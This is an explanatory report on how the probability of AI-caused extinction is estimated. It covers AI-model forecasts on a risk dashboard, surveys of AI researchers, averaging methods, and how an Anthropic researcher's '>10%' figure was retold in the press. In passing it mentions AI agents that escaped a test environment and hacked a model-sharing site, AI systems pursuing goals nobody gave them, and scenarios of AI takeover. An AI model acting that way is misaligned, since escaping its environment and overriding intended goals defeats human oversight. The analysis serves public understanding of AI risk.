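In September 2026 FRI took a different approach with the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard where AI models forecast disasters of several sizes. A catastrophe is again an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, but the models also forecast the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their users' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. People may be able to check forecasts of harm on that scale against actual events within a few years.

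At the launch, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts. The table gives the figures for 10 September 2026 from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), alongside the answers that FRI's panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June of that year.

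| | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates differ in ways that the single figures don't show. Opus 5 gave a 1.5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. FRI also asks for conditional forecasts, which are closer to the advice Stirling recommends. When FRI asked each model to assume that AI abilities would grow faster over the next six months than the model expected, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

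There is some reason to trust AI models' forecasts. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on FRI's own test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that chance could easily explain. But these contests use ordinary questions that close soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) says that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question.

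The models' estimates may also not be independent of the human ones, and a model that repeats a common estimate adds no evidence for it. The models can draw on what Ord, Carlsmith and the 2022 experts published, and their 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% that the AI experts gave in the tournament. The figure in the title of *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is the same one that Ord gave for AI six years earlier.

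The forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check, but they may be weak evidence about extinction. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones because the same process causes both. A cyberattack that costs $220 billion, however, could come from criminals using obedient AI systems, and would then be little evidence of whether AI systems will one day try to take control. Superforecasters in the tournament ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but far below it as a cause of extinction. The smaller harms can also be very far from extinction in scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave the higher probability here, although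 those in the 2022 tournament had been much less worried than experts about extinction.

The scale of harm also contains a value judgement. Treating $220 billion as equal to 100,000 deaths values a life at $2.2 million, and a different value would change which events reach the threshold. Weekly forecasts at many thresholds also won't quickly supply the thousand independent questions needed for rare events, because a single large cyberattack could settle dozens of them at once.

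Some of the smaller harms are more informative than others. If AI systems repeatedly caused serious damage by pursuing goals that nobody had given them, that would be direct evidence about Carlsmith's fourth premise. The sceptics in FRI's follow-up said that this kind of demonstration would change their minds. It would not settle whether governments would respond to such accidents in time, which Carlsmith and Soares disagree about.

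## Surveys asking AI researchers for the chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks large numbers of AI researchers to give a probability in a questionnaire, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament argued about their forecasts for months. The expert estimate from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is 5%, 10%, 16% or 19%, depending on the question and the kind of average.

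### The record up to 2023

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts paid people to take part and gave few hints about the subject beforehand, so that researchers with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely than others to reply. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

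The organisers kept the survey short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents. Everyone got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person then got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the 2023 results. Some of the means come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

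| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause this outcome? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, will its effects be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

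Answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 100%. Julian Kauk of the University of Jena reanalysed them in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second outcome in the table cannot be more likely than the first. Yet the mean answer to the second question was 3.2 points higher. Different people answered the two questions, but with groups this large, a gap of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Describing how a disaster would happen may make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

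The first and last rows are also hard to reconcile. Suppose someone gives AI a 16.2% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment overall, but only a 9% chance of an extremely bad result if high-level machine intelligence exists. That person must think AI more dangerous if it never reaches that level. Few researchers can believe this, so the format of the questions probably affected their answers. The first question asked for a single number, while the last asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

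Wording had an even larger effect on answers about timing. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues accept that if wording changes the answers this much, even the average answer to any one question may be inaccurate.

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two, the date by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps researchers thought the danger depended little on how soon such machines arrived. Or perhaps many of them use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", in which case their answers would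 not change much with the evidence.

### A 2026 survey that asked about worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), from the Department of Science and Technology Studies at University College London, argue that surveys of predictions mask uncertainty. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explains that they valued the answers as evidence of how researchers see the risks, not for their predictive power. They sorted thousands of replies by hand after trying automated methods.

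About 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an AI news article. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks.

The 3% is consistent with the AI Impacts results. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a question about extinction makes everyone consider it. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. Reporting both the 3% and the 16.2% avoids making researchers seem either unconcerned about extinction or preoccupied with it.

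O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 but collected the answers in the summer of 2024, less than a year after the last AI Impacts survey. Their results therefore cannot show how researchers reacted to the rapid progress since that summer.

### How many answers become one number

To report answers ranging from 0% to 100% as one figure, someone has to choose how to combine them. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 15.2%, while the median, the middle answer, is 5%.

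Forecasters often use a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0245

Odds of 0.0245 to one are a probability of about 2.4%. So the same five opinions can give a headline figure of 15%, 5% or 2%. The next table shows how each figure shifts if one person changes their mind.

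| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 2.4% |
| The most worried goes from 60% to 20% | 7.2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| The least worried goes from 0.01% to 1% | 15.4% | 5% | 5.8% |
| The middle person goes from 5% to 9% | 16.0% | 9% | 2.7% |

The choice of averaging method determines whose opinion counts most. The mean depends most on the most worried person, who contributes 12 of its 15.2 percentage points. The least worried person has the most influence on the geometric mean, because moving from one in 10,000 to one in 100 multiplies the odds by about a hundred. Only the middle person affects the median here, and the others could change their estimates a lot without changing it.

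The mean is suitable if each researcher is equally likely to be right and someone must make a single decision now, as in the insurance example above. It also adds up correctly, since the mean probability of extinction from either of two separate causes is the sum of the means for each. The median limits the effect of joke answers and misread questions.

The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five researchers learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so an analyst gets the same result by combining the opinions before or after the news. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. The result is 20.9% if the researchers update first, but 26.4% if the analyst takes the mean first and then doubles its odds.

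In the real survey, the half of respondents who answered 5% or less to the general question contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, while the top twentieth, who answered 70% or more, contributed at least 3.5 points. The geometric mean of odds cannot be calculated from the raw answers because they include both 0%, which would make the result zero, and 100%, which would make the odds infinite. An analyst would have to drop those answers or replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%, and the choice of values could change the result considerably.

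### Why the answers differ so much

Some of the spread may come from different readings of the outcome. "Disempowerment" could mean that machines enslave humanity, or that people gradually leave every important decision to machines that look after them well. Respondents who count the second case should give a higher probability. The higher answers to the question about losing control suggest that people had not considered every route to the outcome when answering the general question. The survey did not ask respondents which futures they had counted, so nobody can tell how much of the spread these different readings explain.

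Different time horizons seem to explain little of the disagreement. The general question set no deadline, so one researcher might have been thinking of 2050 and another of the next thousand years. But when the organisers added "within the next 100 years", the mean estimate fell by less than two percentage points. Most respondents had probably either been thinking of the next century already or paid little attention to the deadline.

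Respondents also strongly preferred round numbers. On the general question, at least half answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most 3% chose anything in between. As a result, a small change in the answers can move the median a lot. On the question about losing control, the share who answered 10% or more was only four points higher, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A newspaper could report this as a doubling of the experts' estimate.

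Surveys also have difficulty measuring very small probabilities. A researcher who answers 0% may mean one in 200 or one in a billion, or may think the question is silly. In the public survey run alongside the 2022 tournament, changing the answer format changed estimates by a factor of about a million. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers may be less affected by the format because they are used to working with numbers. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although one might expect people with practice in reasoning about rare events to give lower ones. When they asked about the causes of AI progress, they received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

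The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, which used an adapted version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers also added a condition that AI development would be "unimpeded", and asked people to choose a range, such as 40–60%, instead of writing a number.

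Much of the spread reflects real disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. That gap is too large to be explained by wording or rounding. The same survey found that only 21% of the AI experts it covered had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea in Carlsmith's report that power helps with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, but people who already find AI risk plausible may also be more likely to read about it.

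Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined where such people disagree. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into premises, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. When they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun, for example, expects defences to improve along with attacks, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Podcast guests are not a random sample of researchers, but the result agrees with what the tournament's organisers found in their follow-up.

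### The same question put to language models

On 6 November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning levels, giving a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
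| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how closely the models agree, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model but had only one from each researcher. His figures for variation between runs imply a standard deviation of about 5.8 points for single answers, which is still only a quarter of the spread among researchers.

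The agreement would be impressive if the models had reached their answers independently, but they learn from much of the same text. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average of N answers is only as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. Kauk did not measure this correlation, which would require knowing the true risk. However, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

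Two other results suggest that the models are repeating a number from their training text. More reasoning barely changed their estimates but widened their intervals, mostly by raising the upper end. Newer models' estimates were no higher or lower than those of older models, but differed less from one another. If the estimates were based on what AI can do, rapid progress would probably have moved them.

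More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, which is harder to explain this way. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. These models may assess the risk better, or they may have learned more from the writing of people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give similar answers. Until someone does this, the 10% is better evidence about what people have written than about AI. If people publish the models' answers and developers train new models on them, the figure could also become more common in that writing.

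### Evidence of widespread concern

Grace and colleagues defend their survey by saying it shows that concern about extinction is common in the field, not limited to a few prominent researchers. This claim does not depend on a precise figure, and the low response rate does not undermine it. On the question that everyone received, about 1,030 people gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have said zero, those 1,030 would still be more than one in twenty of the researchers contacted.

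Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction questions and linked the survey to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Carlsmith's reviews, helped fund the survey. The wording effects described above make the objection to framing serious for anyone who quotes the percentages. It is less serious for the claim that concern is widespread, because other surveys found similar concern without asking for a probability. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

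People who work on the most advanced systems have also expressed concern without giving a probability. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if necessary. As in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, their shared wording may hide a large disagreement, but people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both support this request.

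Widespread concern could still be mistaken. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents were divided on the pace of development, with 35% most optimistic about slower progress and 39% about faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys worded the question differently, so it is uncertain how much opinion changed.

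## "More than 10%": an AI researcher's estimate in the news of September 2026

In September 2026, news outlets from San Francisco to Nairobi reported an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic. He had written on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was one person's estimate, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, which combined the answers of thousands of researchers.

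### From an inside joke to a public statistic

The term "p(doom)" began as a joke. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces it to the late 2000s and the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning with explicit probabilities. The term became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. That year the *New York Times* called it a "morbid new statistic", as Shendruk recalls in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

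As the term spread, people attached similar figures to different events. In 2023 an interviewer pressed Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to the transcript in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton*, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent". In 2025 TechSpot reported that he gave a 10% to 20% chance of AI eventually taking control from humans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range as his estimate for extinction. Hinton may hold both views, but the two events are different, since people could lose control and survive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei at 10% to 25%.

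### What Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X, without giving a probability, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with human goals. His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

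The lack of a plan is a reason to worry, but it does not imply a particular probability. According to a BBC report reprinted in Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models "low" and feared that AI would soon improve itself. He did not explain how AI might kill everyone, or why he chose 10% instead of 3% or 30%. Because he wrote "more than", 10% is a lower bound, and someone who thought the chance was 80% could have written the same post.

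Many commentators treated the post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, which makes the marketing theory less plausible in his case. The writer Cal Newport took the post as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's warning was vague and unproven and gave regulators nothing to act on. She thought it had spread partly because OpenAI's agents had recently given the public a concrete example of AI going wrong by escaping a test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

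### How the estimate changed in the retelling

The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the lower bound but omitted the decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included both, and its subheading put the chance slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the American football playoffs. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) dropped "more than", which turned a lower bound into a best guess. A summary of the article added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.

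Several headlines also combined his two sentences and reported a chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, that is the probability that AI will become able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the probability that it will do so.

The deadline changed the most. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which is about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs until September 2036. Axios introduced the researchers' posts together as a warning about "this decade". In an article attacking the figure as baseless, Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his estimate as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

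To see how much this matters, take the figure as exactly 10% and suppose that the danger is the same every year. About 4.3 years of the ten fall before the end of 2030, so the chance of extinction by then is:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

| Claim | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by September 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within the next decade | 4.4% | 10% |
| 10% by 2030 | 10% | 22% |

Shendruk's version therefore more than doubles the risk. The real difference is probably larger, because Hubinger thought current models posed little danger and so presumably expected most of the risk to come later.

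Some outlets misreported who gave the estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), attributed it to Coxon, who had not given one. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former Anthropic employee, although he still worked there.

### Whether people trusted the number or the speaker

Porter argued that experts turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement, because anyone who follows the same rules should get the same result. Hubinger followed no rules that others could apply, and headline writers relied on his job to explain why his opinion mattered. Axios reported that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when the leader of an Anthropic safety team supported it. Roman Yampolskiy had put the chance at 99.99%, according to Axios, but it was the Anthropic researchers' warnings that reached the general public.

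Coxon's post contained no probability, yet it had more than 150 million views within two days. The BBC counted more than 10 million for Hubinger's reply. Hubinger was replying to a post that was already popular, so the comparison is not a fair test, but it shows that a warning did not need a percentage to attract attention.

The percentage still had some effect. Shendruk thought it made the claim sound scientific, as if Hubinger knew something the public did not. It also let journalists compare his warning with familiar risks. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. And a percentage shifts the argument towards the size of the risk, because people who argue over 1% or 10% have already accepted that AI is dangerous. GDN Online described the debate as moving from whether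 AI is dangerous to how dangerous it is.

On this evidence, the estimate's authority came mostly from Hubinger's position and a little from its being a number. That is closer to the personal authority of Porter's accountants than to mechanical objectivity. It helps explain why Hubinger was accused of marketing even though he gave a figure. People who suspected his motives could not recalculate his 10%, as opponents of the Army Corps of Engineers could check its estimates of canal freight.

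Hubinger was writing in what Axios calls a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community that uses this dialect. Their abstract, on the website of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), lists four activities that sustain the community's beliefs: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions like the one Bates entered. The researchers argue that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and that outsiders must understand this culture to evaluate the claims.

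Their account is a reason not to count Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as three independent witnesses, since all three worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. It does not show that they are wrong, because people can also share a belief when the evidence for it is good, and safety researchers at Anthropic see models that the public does not.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

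Shendruk took much of her argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor do not mind researchers making such forecasts, but object to governments relying on them. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, for example if it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or a record of good judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

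Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers have one, and their estimates are accurate enough for setting premiums, although they may vary by perhaps 20% with the choice of data. Choosing a reference class is harder for political forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these cases whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

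Deduction needs a reliable theory. In one story Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he knows the man is searching six plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and calculate roughly how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that does not address whether people could control such an AI.

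Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. The participants' written reasons resembled anyone else's speculation about superintelligence.

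A good record on other questions does not help much either, because overestimating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who knows every true probability but never reports less than 1%. If the questions covered events of every level of probability, it would take about a hundred million of them to expose this habit under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The totals are so large partly because the habit affects only one question in a hundred.

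They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and inside the safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. This argument is about who bears the burden of proof and provides no evidence about the size of the risk.

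Narayanan and Kapoor's last complaint is that the numbers are not even a good way to communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They would prefer experts to express their fears in words, although Kent's experience suggests that officials would misread the words too.

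### What could prove the estimate wrong

The Cosmos Institute essay adds that nothing could show a p(doom) to be mistaken. If someone gives a 30% chance of catastrophe and none occurs, they can point to the other 70%. By contrast, when the London merchant John Graunt used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, anyone who doubted him could repeat the sums. The essay concludes that a probability is useful only if it can be checked against the world and corrected.

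Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out a 30% forecast of rain, which no single day's weather can refute. The essay accepts that people can check a forecaster's calibration, so its remaining objection is that there are too few comparable events.

But parts of Hubinger's reasoning can be tested. He expects AI to improve itself and says that nobody has a plan for aligning the result, and events in the next few years could prove him wrong on either point. The essay recommends research on claims of this kind, such as whether a certain way of training makes models deceptive. It also complains, fairly, that people call p(doom) a rough guide when challenged but then use it to calculate how to spend money.

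In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still not know which systems to regulate. An arts reporter who heard about Coxon's post asked Forlini what to do about the apocalypse, but Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate did not offer much guidance on that.

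Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects AI to kill everyone, has also objected to the habit of asking for a p(doom). In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, since the answer shows how they think the danger works. The two Carlsmith reviewers both arrived at 2%, one because advanced AI seemed far off and the other because they thought people would handle it well. They would presumably have given very different answers to Yudkowsky's question.

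Others in the field doubt that this question is better. It does not specify who would carry out the policy, and several partial measures may work together where no single one would. Every policy also leaves some risk, so anyone who asks what would "prevent" extinction has to decide what probability is low enough. Some researchers who dislike p(doom) still use conditional estimates, such as the chance of an AI takeover if the leading company is careful and years ahead of its rivals. These are close to what Stirling recommends.

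### An unreliable number is not a small one

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably make matters worse. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. The reader is right, because the lack of a reference class and a theory counts against an estimate of 0.01% as much as against one of 10%.

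Hinton seems to hold this view. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Harford notes that Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网, he also thought it would be silly to say only 1%. These remarks can be consistent, since someone who cannot count the beans in a jar can still reject a guess of ten. But Hinton's reason for doubting estimates was that humanity has never faced a technology that might soon be more intelligent than people, which makes both high and low estimates uncertain.

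Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this is enough to justify caution and research. One reader objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, and that language models were no evidence it was near because they lacked necessary abilities. Rapid progress since January 2026, including hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems, has made that objection much weaker. Chappell's 1% is a minimum for the arrival of superintelligence. The minimum for extinction is lower because it also depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

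The philosopher Huw Price argues for acting on weak evidence in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which he wrote in 2023 after the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He supports this with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency departments investigate many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

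Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Aviation has about three serious accidents a year in roughly 36 million flights, or about one in ten million. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher. Even if Hubinger has overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the risk is still a thousand times too high by this standard. One figure is per flight and the other per decade, but no sensible change of units would close so large a gap, and closing it would take independent reasons to think the risk is extremely small.

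Price agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the burden of proof is unequal, but they place it on opposite sides. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a government that restricts AI to a court that takes away someone's freedom, while Price compares a society that ignores warnings to a hospital that sends patients with chest pain home. Both comparisons can be right for different measures. Paying for research or requiring companies to test their models is like an extra hospital examination and needs little proof. A long ban on AI development would do much more harm, including through any medical treatments it delayed, so it needs better evidence.

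The weakest part of Price's argument is the comparison with the Challenger space shuttle. Engineers warned against its launch in 1986, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. The case supports listening to the people closest to a technology. But the engineers who opposed the launch could name the part that would fail, a rubber seal, and explain that cold weather would cause it to fail, whereas Hubinger named no comparable failure in his post.

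The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids the question of how large the risk is. He had agreed to advise a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried to be. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

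0.001 × 8,300,000,000 people = 8,300,000 lives

The starting risk does not appear in this calculation. Lowering it from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as lowering it from 1% to 0.9%. Someone who rejects Hubinger's figure can therefore accept Gowers's reasoning, as long as they think the risk is at least 0.1%. But the result depends on how much the research lowers the risk.

| Effect of the research | Expected lives saved |
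|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points (Gowers's case) | 8.3 million |
| Removes 0.1% of a 10% risk | 830,000 |
| Lowers the risk by one in a million | 8,300 |
| Raises the risk by one in a million, for example by speeding up AI | −8,300 |

Nobody has data to show which row is right, so Gowers has replaced an unknown risk with an unknown effect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. The comparison is unfair to Gowers, because he uses a finite loss and a probability that is not tiny. Research by a small institute also costs little compared with the value of even 8,300 lives. The calculation would be much less convincing as an argument for an expensive policy that might do harm.

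### Christiano's "high risk"

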